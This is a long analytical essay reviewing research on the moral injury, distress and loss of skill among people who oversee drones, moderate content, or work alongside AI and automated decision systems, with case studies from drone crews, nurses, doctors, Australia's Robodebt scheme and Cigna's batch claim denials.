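Neither group simply oversees AI. The crews in these studies flew the aircraft and guided the missiles themselves, and moderators judge what other people have posted, even if software picked out the posts. Someone supervising a weapon that chose its own targets would be closer to an AI overseer. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) disputes the idea that such weapons would spare soldiers moral injury.

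Drone crews and content moderators can still help to show whether working through a screen makes people stop caring, and which parts of such a job harm them. Their rates of illness can't be applied to people who oversee AI systems in other jobs, because a benefits official, for example, doesn't have to guide a missile onto a person.

### How many drone crew members have PTSD?

Devitt writes that 6.15% of drone pilots suffer from PTSD. The figure, which she took second-hand, comes from *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), an online survey of 715 US Air Force drone personnel. All 715 had watched at least one traumatic event in real time, so the figure does not describe drone crews in general. About 44 met the criteria for PTSD on a symptom checklist, which is not a clinician's diagnosis.

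Whether 6.15% is high depends on the comparison. *Drone Personnel* (2017) describes two comparisons with pilots of crewed aircraft, with different results. Otto and Webber studied 709 US drone pilots between 2003 and 2011 and found that about one in twelve had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling, which was not significantly different from the rate among pilots of crewed aircraft. Chappelle and McDonald found that 5% of 670 drone pilots had symptoms that put them at high risk of PTSD, against 1% of 751 pilots of crewed aircraft. The different measures may explain the different results. A diagnosis can stop an Air Force pilot from flying, so both groups have a reason to avoid one, and a real difference in symptoms might not appear in their medical records.

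U.S. Army drone operators were diagnosed with PTSD less often than other enlisted soldiers. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 had operated drones. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. The operators were younger and less likely to have been in combat, but their risk of a diagnosis was still 34% lower after adjustment for these and other differences. They were also less likely to be screened for PTSD, and the analysis accounted for this. These results are consistent with Chappelle and McDonald, because drone crews could easily have more PTSD than other pilots but less than soldiers in an army that includes infantry.

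Devitt says that most drone pilots have neither PTSD nor moral injury. The figures support her on PTSD. She is probably right about moral injury too, but none of these studies measured how common it is. According to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), the final draft of the US defence bill required the Pentagon to study how common moral injury, PTSD, burnout and other conditions are in these jobs.

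### Does distance make people detached?

In about 2014, Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer with experience of flying drones, interviewed 111 drone crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone remotely. Of these, 84% said they felt mentally engaged in combat, and only 3.6% reported no emotional, social or cognitive reaction to their first strike. Campo was investigating the "PlayStation mentality" that some critics of drone warfare expected, in which crews thousands of miles from their targets would see blips on a screen and kill without much thought. None of the crew members thought the work was like playing a video game, and some found the comparison insulting.

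About 16% said they felt disconnected, but some may not have been indifferent. Several crew members were frustrated that they never got to plan a mission or discuss it afterwards with the troops they supported. Their complaint resembles that of the university tutors who could not tell whether their corrections to an AI assistant made any difference.

Crew members had an obvious reason to tell a fellow officer that they took killing seriously. Their accounts of their own actions are slightly better evidence. Twenty-two of them, more than a third of those Campo asked, said they had delayed or refused a strike because something did not feel right. All 22 believed they had prevented unintended deaths, though this is only their own account.

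Those 22 could refuse, and their refusal made a difference. Their example suggests that people can stay morally engaged at a great distance, but it does not show what happens to someone who is both distant and powerless.

The camera also shows crews their targets up close. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews from 2016 to 2018 with current and former crew of the Royal Air Force's Reaper drones and with their partners. One pilot described watching a man for weeks, learning when he ate and drove to the mosque, and seeing him play with his children. After the strike, the crew stayed overhead and watched his wife and children as people brought them the body. The crew of a conventional aircraft often could not have stayed long enough to see this. Lee's paradox is that Reaper crews work farther from their targets than any earlier aircrew, but see them about as closely as pilots did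 in the First World War.

In Veteran Hub's *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (2026), a Ukrainian veteran also rejects the comparison with a computer game and describes physically feeling the flight over houses and rivers, as if the operator had wings. The veteran adds "at least I don't", allowing that colleagues may feel differently.

Campo's results cast some doubt on the idea that close watching is what harms drone crews. Crew members who had tracked a target for a long time reacted no differently from those who had not, and high-definition video made no difference either. All of them denied forming a personal connection with a target, though they may have been reluctant to admit an attachment to someone they had killed. If they were not, the most likely explanation is that long observation makes the work vivid without making it much more harmful, at least when the crew still believes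 the target is legitimate.

People's reactions also differ a great deal. One experienced Reaper crew member told Lee about being "absolutely cold" during a strike, while two others eventually could not kill even a lawful target. Jake, a sensor operator, hated having killed people, even from a distance, and also hated that over time he had become able to live with it.

### What the crews found hardest

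Nobody was shooting at these crews, so fear for their own lives cannot explain their symptoms. In the 2019 Air Force survey, people who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, or felt that they shared responsibility for harm to bystanders, were more likely to meet the PTSD criteria. Feeling responsible is clearly a moral matter, while seeing the enemy kill someone could cause horror, helplessness or both. The survey cannot show whether the feeling of responsibility came before the symptoms, since people with PTSD symptoms may look back on an event and feel more responsible than they did at the time.

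Campo found a similar pattern. Compared with a crew member's first strike, the odds of a negative emotional reaction were 3 times as high when friendly troops were in danger, 4.1 times as high when the strike caused or nearly caused unintended damage, and 7.2 times as high when it did the same with unintended casualties. Such missions were few, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but near misses and mistakes plausibly trouble people more than killing the intended target does.

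Lee's interviewees also repeatedly describe being unable to help. Simmo, a sensor operator, returned from volunteering on a school trip and 18 hours later was watching a prisoner being beheaded, "powerless to do anything about it". Johnny, a pilot, was watching over a group of soldiers when a bomb hidden under a puddle destroyed their vehicle, and he could not forget the feeling of impotence. Lee thinks the term "moral injury" is most likely to fit crews who witness an atrocity they cannot stop, see something that grievously violates their beliefs, or accidentally harm an innocent person. He offers these cases as illustrations and does not claim that the people involved had a moral injury.

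Another crew member, Ross, found called-off strikes harder than completed ones, because the crew had to leave a dangerous person free to hurt others. Nearby civilians were often the reason for calling off a strike. Ross may have thought these decisions were right and still found them hard to bear. An overseer's distress at being unable to act therefore doesn't prove that the rule stopping her is bad.

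Simmo and Johnny did not cause the deaths they saw, so they are more like someone who monitors an automated system and cannot stop it than an official who has to sign a wrongful cut. The sensor operators are a better comparison for people who take part without having the main say. They keep the camera on the target and guide the missile in, but the pilot has more responsibility. Campo found that sensor operators reported more negative reactions than pilots in 14 of 15 categories. There was reason to expect pilots to react worse, because British doctors in the Second World War had blamed pilots' higher rate of breakdown on their responsibility.

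The differences between crew members are only limited evidence that having less authority makes killing harder to live with, which would support the argument about nominal oversight. The clearest difference was in the crews' thoughts about killing, and few of the others were large enough to rule out chance. Experience could also explain the pattern, since some of the pilots had previously flown fighters or bombers, and they had the mildest reactions of any group.

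Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) set out to measure moral injury itself in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*. They gave about 370 drone personnel the Moral Injury Events Scale and asked how often they had witnessed 16 kinds of combat event. Events involving non-combatants or a feeling of responsibility had the strongest links with moral injury, especially with the part of the scale about witnessing wrongs. Overall, what people had witnessed mattered about twice as much as how well colleagues and leaders supported them.

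The scale mostly records events, so part of this result follows from the questions themselves. Someone who has watched civilians die will naturally agree that they have seen morally wrong acts. Colon Rivera and colleagues also point out that people with the worst experiences may be more likely to leave, in which case a survey of serving crews would miss them.

### Long hours and isolation

Some of the harm has more ordinary causes, such as long hours. In the 2019 survey, people who worked 51 or more hours a week had higher odds of meeting the PTSD criteria. Reaper crews were supposed to work six days and then have three off, but Lee found that they seldom got even that. Their partners described constant tiredness and thought that two and a half to three years was as long as anyone should do the job without an extended break.

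One man's wife almost collapsed in tears when she came home from an intense period of operations. He attributed this partly to exhaustion and partly to what she had been doing that day. Researchers also have difficulty separating these causes, because busy periods bring both longer hours and more deaths. To do so, they would need to compare people who work similar hours on different kinds of mission.

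Isolation is another possible cause. Devitt mentions drone pilots who work physically alone and travel each day between a military base and their family. Campo found that crew members whose squadrons did not usually socialise after a mission were more than three times as likely to report a negative emotional reaction to their first strike. Talking to colleagues may protect people, but squadrons that socialise may also have better leaders or shorter shifts.

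None of these causes requires a moral conflict. A claims reviewer who works sixty hours a week alone at home might become exhausted even if she agreed with all of the software's decisions. An employer who finds distress among its overseers should therefore check their hours before blaming the decisions.

### Disturbing material and disagreeable rules

A content moderator who watches a video of a killing and takes it down may have nightmares from the exposure, but she has done what she thinks is right. If the platform's rules require her to leave up a campaign of mockery that is driving a teenager to despair, she may go home ashamed, even though she has seen nothing gruesome. The second case concerns her agency and resembles that of a benefits official who signs a cut she thinks is wrong.

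Clinical research on moderators deals mainly with exposure to graphic material. Some moderators screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, by Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues in Barcelona (2024), describes a moderator with PTSD. The case shows that serious illness can follow the work, but not how often it does. *When Testing AI Tests Us* treats the harm from repeated exposure as well documented, and cites Spence and colleagues' survey of 188 moderators as an example of the link between exposure and distress.

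*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. A response rate of about 80% is good for this kind of study, since it leaves fewer people whose problems might be missed. The questionnaires covered psychological distress, wellbeing and secondary trauma, which is the trauma people can develop from seeing what happened to others. These measures cannot separate the two cases above, because guilt over a post that a moderator had to leave up could raise her distress score just as nightmares about a video could.

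*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators' self-reported wellbeing for 18 months while they took part in a psychological support programme. Tracking people over time is better than questioning them once. Such support may well help moderators cope with what they see, but it would not give them any say over the rules.

The case that moderators suffer moral injury rests mostly on argument. *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) says the problem is particularly acute for moderators and data labellers, who must comply with decisions they object to or lose their jobs. It also describes employees who win praise or promotion for work that conflicts with their values, and others who see a harm their company could reduce but chooses to ignore. These situations are plausible causes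 of moral injury, and they resemble nominal oversight much more than watching a violent video does.

Skeadas and colleagues offer no measurements of moderators and call for research to provide them. They also state that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury, but that figure probably reflects exposure to troubling events more than lasting harm.

### What automated filters might change

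Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues say that the volume of posts and the psychological effects on moderators have encouraged companies to use AI filters. Human moderators are still needed because harmful content keeps changing and cultures disagree about what is acceptable. If filters remove the obvious violations, moderators may see fewer gruesome videos but spend more of the day on disputed cases, in which they are more likely to disagree with the rules. Filters could also have the opposite effect if they sent moderators a steady supply of the worst material to confirm. A study of moderators before and after a company introduced a filter would therefore need to record both what they saw and how often they had to apply a rule they thought was wrong.

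AI also creates new jobs that involve disturbing material, and can shift the work of viewing it from platform moderators to people who prepare data for AI. Skeadas and colleagues report that Kenyan workers who labeled graphic content for Meta and OpenAI through their employer, Sama, began legal action in 2023, citing PTSD, depression and anxiety. Some earned as little as a couple of dollars an hour.

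Red-teamers are exposed to harmful material because they try to make AI models produce it, so that developers can find weaknesses. *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains that they have to invent ways past a model's safeguards, record the disturbing result and start again. They could be a useful comparison group for moderators. If exposure is the main problem, red-teamers and moderators who see similar material should be about equally distressed. If powerlessness matters more, red-teamers should be less distressed when developers fix the weaknesses they find, unless they feel guilty about having asked for the material.

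### Which features go with harm?

Watching violence on a screen seems to explain only part of the harm. Campo notes that drone crews can watch a large archive of recorded strikes. He found no sign that watching them had caused widespread problems, but killing someone through the same kind of screen affected nearly everyone. However, the military selects and trains its crews, and they do not watch recordings all day as a moderator might. For drone crews, the best-supported risk is seeing harm to innocent people and feeling partly responsible for it.

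The evidence on powerlessness is vivid but comes mostly from interviews. The drone surveys link symptoms to what people saw and how responsible they felt, but do not separate people who could have prevented the harm from those who could not. Simmo might therefore have been just as distressed by the beheading had an attempt to stop it failed.

Betrayal is also hard to isolate. In Colon Rivera and colleagues' study, support from leaders was linked mainly to the questions about betrayal. This finding is modest, because people who feel betrayed by their leaders are unlikely to describe them as supportive. The Kenyan workers' claims include unfair dismissal, suppression of unions and inadequate mental health support, so their distress could come from their employer's conduct as well as from the images. A court might decide whether the employer wronged them without establishing how much each cause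 contributed to their distress.

Most benefits officials never watch an eviction, so they avoid the risk that the drone studies document best. An employer hoping to keep officials morally engaged by showing them the consequences of their decisions would expose them to some of that risk.

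## Evidence from clinicians, benefits staff and claims reviewers

Nurses know the patients that a machine gives them advice about, and many benefits staff have to speak to the people whose debts a computer calculated. Their work is closer to AI oversight than flying a drone is, because a machine produces a recommendation or decision and they are accountable for what follows. Researchers have studied nurses and doctors who use AI, but the best-documented cases from benefits offices and insurers involve simpler software that followed fixed rules. Those cases apply to AI overseers only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close, because an official who cannot change a result is in much the same position whether AI or simple arithmetic produced it.

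### Nurses and AI alerts

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually adding AI tools to its electronic records. One tool gave each patient a colour-coded risk score and prompted nurses to escalate care when the risk passed a threshold. Another reordered nurses' task lists by urgency, and a third suggested text for their notes.

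The main outcome was how strongly nurses intended to override the AI. They read eight scenarios, such as one in which a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the recommendation, giving a total between 8 and 40. A 12-item scale measured alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to prompts after seeing too many. Ten items adapted from a standard nursing scale measured moral distress, including one about pressure to follow a system's recommendation against one's own clinical judgement. Seven items measured psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can question decisions and admit mistakes without suffering for it. Other scales measured mental workload, sleep problems, resilience and how appropriate nurses thought it was to accept or question the AI's output.

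Clej and colleagues sorted the nurses into three groups using only the six measures of strain and support, then compared the groups' attitudes to AI. The least strained group, 26.8% of the nurses, had the weakest intention to override, and the researchers called them over-trusting. The most strained group, 32.2%, had the strongest intention to override and the least psychological safety, and the researchers called them "resistant". They described the remaining 41.0%, who fell in between, as having balanced trust.

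These labels are stronger than the evidence supports. Nobody checked whether the alerts were correct, so the "over-trusting" nurses may have trusted the tools as much as the tools deserved. The "resistant" nurses may also have been less resistant than the name suggests. When the researchers divided the nurses by alert fatigue instead, the average intention to override rose from 9.4 in the least fatigued group to 18.9 in the most fatigued, which is still well below the scale's midpoint of 24.

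Alert fatigue had the strongest association with the intention to override, even after adjustment for the other measures and for the nurses' age, experience, unit and shifts. Nurses who scored five points higher on alert fatigue scored about 1.6 points higher on intention, on average. However, this link was partly built into the questionnaire, because the alert-fatigue scale covered whether nurses dismissed alerts without fully reading them, and the outcome scale covered whether they would dismiss alerts.

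Moral distress was also associated with the intention to override in its own right, and it accounted for about a third (33.6%) of the link between alert fatigue and that intention. Perhaps constant prompts push nurses to act against their judgement, which distresses them and leads them to resist. The indirect link through moral distress was more than three times as strong among nurses with low psychological safety as among those with high (0.142 against 0.041). Nurses who can speak up may take their doubts to a colleague and have less need to override the software.

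But the distrust could have come first, since a nurse who already distrusts the tools will find it more distressing to be expected to follow them. Clej and colleagues questioned the nurses only once, so they could not tell which came first, and they describe their results as a source of hypotheses. They also measured intentions at a single hospital and had no record of which alerts nurses had overridden. Only 47 of the nurses (19.7%) had received formal training on any of the tools, so some answers may reflect a general opinion of AI more than experience with it.

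Even so, the results count against a simple form of the third premise, that strain wears people down until they accept whatever the machine recommends. In Timișoara, distress was associated with more resistance to the AI's advice, and the nurses under the least strain were the most willing to accept it. A hospital could not assume that calm staff were checking the software carefully.

One defence of the premise is that it concerns people who cannot change the outcome, and these nurses could override the AI. Another is that a nurse who overrides an alert is not necessarily morally engaged. The survey counts ignoring an alert as overriding it, so an exhausted nurse who has stopped reading the screen looks the same as one who doubts the AI. In a benefits office where the official's job is to sign, someone equally exhausted would sign and look obedient. A study that recorded why nurses dismissed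 each alert could separate those who disagreed with the AI from those who had stopped paying attention.

### Doctors who feel relieved but remain responsible

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 trainee general practitioners in south-west Germany, who showed little sign of distress. Nearly all used AI at least several times a week, mostly through free tools on their own devices. A typical use was to ask for diagnoses they might have missed. Nobody had assigned them to oversee a system, and they could ignore the AI's answers.

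Most participants said that the doctor makes the decision, and eleven said explicitly that responsibility stays with the doctor. They did not think "the AI said so" could justify a treatment. But participants also described relief, because an outside opinion made decisions feel easier. Several found this potentially misleading, since their actual responsibility had not changed. Seven said AI might make doctors feel less responsible or lead them to hand decisions over.

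That possibility fits the experiments with Belgian cadets, who felt less responsible when software advised them, although they still made every decision. But the trainees were partly speculating about doctors in general, and people who want to appear conscientious may be reluctant to admit feeling less responsible themselves. Working alone may also explain their relief. One trainee explained that a hospital doctor can call a senior physician, while a doctor in general practice is more inclined to ask an AI. A senior physician can share responsibility for the advice, but another trainee pointed out that software could do something similar only if its manufacturer accepted legal liability.

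Most of the seven hospital doctors interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) did not expect to lose their clinical autonomy because of AI. All seven had used an AI system that recommended antibiotics for sepsis, which makes their opinions more useful than those of doctors imagining such a tool. But the interviews, held in 2024, lasted a median of 21 minutes and were mainly meant to test questions for later research, so they cannot show how common this confidence is.

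The doctors' reservations are more informative. Some expected pressure to cut costs if AI saved money. One imagined health insurers urging hospitals to listen to the AI. Another said that if the AI disagreed with a planned treatment, it "would make me feel uncertain". Doctors can therefore keep the formal power to decide but find it harder to use because of their employer or their own doubts. Neither set of interviews was designed to measure moral injury, and the people interviewed in both could still reject the AI's advice.

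### Who should answer for the AI's mistakes?

The trainees' view that responsibility stays with the doctor is also official policy in parts of medicine. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, stated in an April 2024 policy that the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). A straightforward argument for this policy is that doctors already answer for decisions based on laboratory tests, guidelines and colleagues' opinions, and their job includes spotting bad advice.

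Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that leaving clinicians with all the responsibility is unjust. A doctor can ask a colleague to explain her reasoning, but some AI systems cannot explain theirs in a way a doctor could check. The company selling such a system markets it as able to find things clinicians cannot, then warns clinicians to double-check what it finds. A doctor is at fault if she follows a wrong recommendation, or if she rejects a correct one and the patient suffers, but she has no reliable way to tell whether a recommendation is correct.

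Ashoo, who is also a physician, adds that verifying an AI's answer takes much of the work that the AI was supposed to save. A doctor must check that the sources exist, that the AI interpreted them correctly and that the conclusion suits the patient. Ashoo cites a 2026 test in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in AI-generated medical information. The cases were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better, but the result makes it hard to rely on a doctor's review as a safeguard.

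Smith and colleagues argue that people are responsible for a result if they acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. The company that makes the AI meets both conditions, because nobody forced it to sell the system and it can foresee that the system will sometimes make errors that clinicians miss. The clinician may be less free if a national health body has endorsed the tool, the hospital has paid for it, her insurer expects her to use it or the patient has asked for it. Smith and colleagues conclude that developers should share responsibility with clinicians and hospitals, and that printing a warning does not release developers from it.

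Their main example does not fit this argument very well. Researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It learned to associate asthma with a lower risk, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients so intensively that few of them died. No hospital used the model, but a clinician who trusted it might have sent home a patient who needed intensive care. A competent doctor should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so she could have caught this error, and Smith and colleagues accept that she would share the blame. The example is better evidence that tired people miss errors they are able to catch. The case for relieving the doctor of blame is strongest when no clinician could have detected the error, and weaker when the system gives reasons she can check.

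Sharing responsibility might also make each person less careful. In Bandura's punishment experiment, participants punished more harshly when they shared responsibility. Smith and colleagues want each party to answer for its own part, under criteria agreed before anyone uses the system. This could limit the problem, but they offer no evidence of how clinicians would feel under it.

The dispute matters for moral injury because a rule about blame can affect how doctors judge themselves. When a patient sues for negligence, the employer usually pays the compensation, but Smith and colleagues point out that the doctor can still suffer personally and professionally. If her profession has taught her that she is responsible for every harm involving AI, she may also find it harder to accept that she could not have prevented a particular harm.

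### Staff who objected to Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, compared it with the fortnightly reports and calculated a debt from the difference. This caused serious errors for people with irregular work. Someone who earned well for six months, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits, would appear to have been earning the whole time she was on them.

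Officials had reason to know this before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated manually. That year a lawyer in another department advised that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials later removed explicit mention of averaging from the proposal that went to ministers. Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme raised more than half a million inaccurate debts, as Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*.

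*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes five of the people who worked on the scheme and sent anonymous accounts to the Royal Commission investigating it. A former employee of Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, said staff recognised from the first day that averaging was unfair and objected at meetings, but managers told them it was none of their business and threatened those who wanted to take the matter higher. Another said the department dismissed them after they complained to senior officials about the calculations. A third described a colleague who told a meeting that the idea was illegal and was not invited again.

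Another former employee had loved the job and taken the duty of care to clients seriously. Before Robodebt, this person could shrug off abuse from callers, confident of having treated them properly. Once it began, their anger seemed justified, and some callers said they would die because of what the employee had done. The employee knew that much more senior people had made the decision, yet wrote, "I was the one actively hurting people", and resigned.

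The employee attributed the decision to senior officials but still felt like the person doing the harm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerless people feel less responsible. This feeling is close to the agent-regret that Williams described in the lorry driver, except that the employee was able to leave and did so.

The remaining account shows how distress and withdrawal can occur together. After hearing day after day from people in debt, this employee "stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong", drank at lunch, often called in sick and took breaks to avoid the work. The employee was also so ashamed that they let callers abuse them, and wrote, "To this day I think I deserved it." A manager might have noticed only the withdrawal and thought the employee no longer cared. Shame that lasts for years fits moral injury, but the account is too short to show how far it disrupted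 the person's life, and the work may not have been its only cause.

This employee behaved very differently from the nurses who intended to override AI alerts. The nurses could act on their disagreement by dismissing a prompt, while staff at Centrelink had objected to their managers without effect. Distress may therefore lead people to resist when resistance has some effect, and to give up or resign when it doesn't. The two sources are too different to prove this, but it would explain why the survey and the testimony seem to conflict.

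Some staff may have had more power than they felt they had, or worked near someone who did. The employee who reported being dismissed had seen the department cancel a client's $10,000 debt in about 55 minutes after the client threatened suicide, so someone evidently had the power to cancel debts, at least in an emergency.

Other staff gave evidence under their own names. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink worker, had warned within the department in 2017 that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. The Canberra Times reports that she was among several public servants who told the commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes similar doubts well above the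 front line, where an assistant director in the department's compliance branch worried in 2014 that colleagues were putting the policy forward without testing it.

Taren Preston, then a social worker at the department, saw the effects on her colleagues. Her caseload doubled, and more of the staff she dealt with were distressed. According to Shepparton News, she testified that senior officers would answer "so sad, too bad" when she told them how upset people were. If she remembered this accurately, the detachment was clearest in people who did not have to take the calls. This fits Bandura's view that harm is easiest to disregard when one does not see it. The officers may also have been hiding their own discomfort.

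The testimony cannot show how many employees felt this way, because people who were ashamed or angry had more reason to write to a Royal Commission than those who had stopped caring. Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the union that represents the staff, wrote that Robodebt was the final straw for hundreds, if not thousands, of employees who quit. That is a union leader's estimate, and some of those employees may have had several reasons for leaving. The head of Services Australia, the department's successor, accepted that the harm extended to employees. *Purging robodebt infection from APS will take time, Skinner tells staff* (Coade, 2023) quotes her acknowledging the hurt to "customers and our own staff".

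The conflict has continued since the scheme ended. In July 2026 Neilson reported that Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer, was suing the Australian government over mistreatment that she says followed her complaints about Robodebt. A court has yet to rule on her allegations. If they are true, she suffered for speaking up even after the commission had found the scheme unlawful and unfair.

The Robodebt evidence supports Shay's account of moral injury better than the hospital evidence does. The stakes were high, people with legitimate authority ran the scheme, and managers silenced staff who were right about it. But shame appears in the Robodebt accounts at least as clearly as anger at the managers, so an employee who has been betrayed may also blame herself.

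The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff properly when designing new programmes and create ways for managers to review and answer their feedback. It also called for more social workers to support both recipients and staff. Social workers might help employees after upsetting phone calls, but reducing the number of those calls would have required managers to act on staff objections.

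### Insurance doctors who signed denials in batches

In an investigation with The Capitol Forum, the news organisation ProPublica obtained internal records showing that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, far less time than anyone would need to read a file.

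Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. An algorithm flagged claims in which the procedure did not match the diagnosis, and company doctors, called medical directors, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

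Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors' signatures made it look as if they had done this review, but their oversight was nominal. They had the training to judge whether a test was necessary, but under the system they had neither the records nor the time. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

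Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that ProPublica was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews did not keep anyone from getting care, because they took place after treatment, and it declined to answer further questions. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that colleagues used the system to reject claims quickly, and the retired executive who had developed it said no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. He defended it as a cheap way to refuse claims that the company was entitled to refuse.

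Some of the refusals were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients were likely to get that far, since Cigna had estimated that only 5% would appeal.

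There is much less evidence of how the doctors felt. Two who had left the company thought the system was unfair to patients, and one of them called it "very frustrating". Frustration is much less serious than moral injury, and it might have been mild. ProPublica does not describe any medical director who objected to a manager and was punished or ignored. Some executives questioned whether such fast denials were legal, and the company's lawyers said they were.

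The doctors may have become detached, but they may also have believed that the list was medically sound and that their signature was a formality. They had several of the excuses Bandura described, since somebody else had written the list, the algorithm had applied it and the patient could appeal. Unlike the Centrelink staff, who spent their days on the phone with people in debt, the doctors did not meet the patients or hear from them when the bill arrived. That difference could explain why one group described shame and the other frustration.

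However, the stakes also differed. An unexpected bill for a few hundred dollars is unpleasant, but a large false debt can be catastrophic for someone living on benefits. The Royal Commission invited employees to describe their experiences, while the former Cigna doctors spoke to reporters anonymously because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. The doctors who signed the most denials could best say whether the work had ever troubled them, but the three ProPublica tried to contact didn't reply.

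## Whether working with AI erodes clinicians' skill and moral judgement

The argument's fourth premise is that overseers lose skill because they no longer practise the judgements they have to check. The best evidence comes from doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel. These doctors have more control than nominal overseers, because they carry out the whole examination themselves and can ignore the software. But they still have to decide whether the software is right, and researchers can measure how well they work without it.

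### Losing a skill, never learning it and learning it wrongly

Deskilling is losing an ability one already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning to judge badly by accepting an AI's mistakes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces this set of terms to the doctors Berzin and Topol.

All of these could happen in one benefits office. An official who calculated payments by hand for fifteen years may get worse at it once software takes over. A recruit who has only seen the software's results may never learn to do it. If the software handles irregular earnings wrongly, as Robodebt did, the recruit may also come to believe its method is correct.

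Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling would look much the same to a manager, who would see an official miss an error, but researchers need different comparisons to tell them apart. They test for deskilling by comparing the same people before and after they start using AI, and for never-skilling by comparing people who trained with AI to people who trained without it. Mis-skilling is harder to detect, because researchers would have to find the AI's typical mistakes in work that people had done alone. Long experience protects clinicians only partly, since even a veteran may know little about a particular condition.

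### Two studies of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancerous, and endoscopists who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients tend to prevent more cancers. AI tools help by marking possible polyps on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that was active only on some days. The main analysis compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those performed without AI in the three months after.

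Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

| | Poland | Norway |
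|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Timing of the later unaided procedures | While AI was still in use on other days | After the endoscopists had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by eye |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% (226 of 795) | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
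| Later detection without AI | 22.4% (145 of 648) | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means endoscopists became less likely to find something. Chance alone would not easily explain the Polish decline, but both Norwegian intervals include 1, the value for no change. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. According to Scientific American, he thinks more research is needed to confirm the Polish finding.

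### Was the Polish decline a loss of skill?

The Polish endoscopists are very unlikely to have lacked practice. They had more than 27 years' experience on average, and they still performed at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. If AI did make them worse within three months, it probably changed how carefully they looked rather than what they could recognise.

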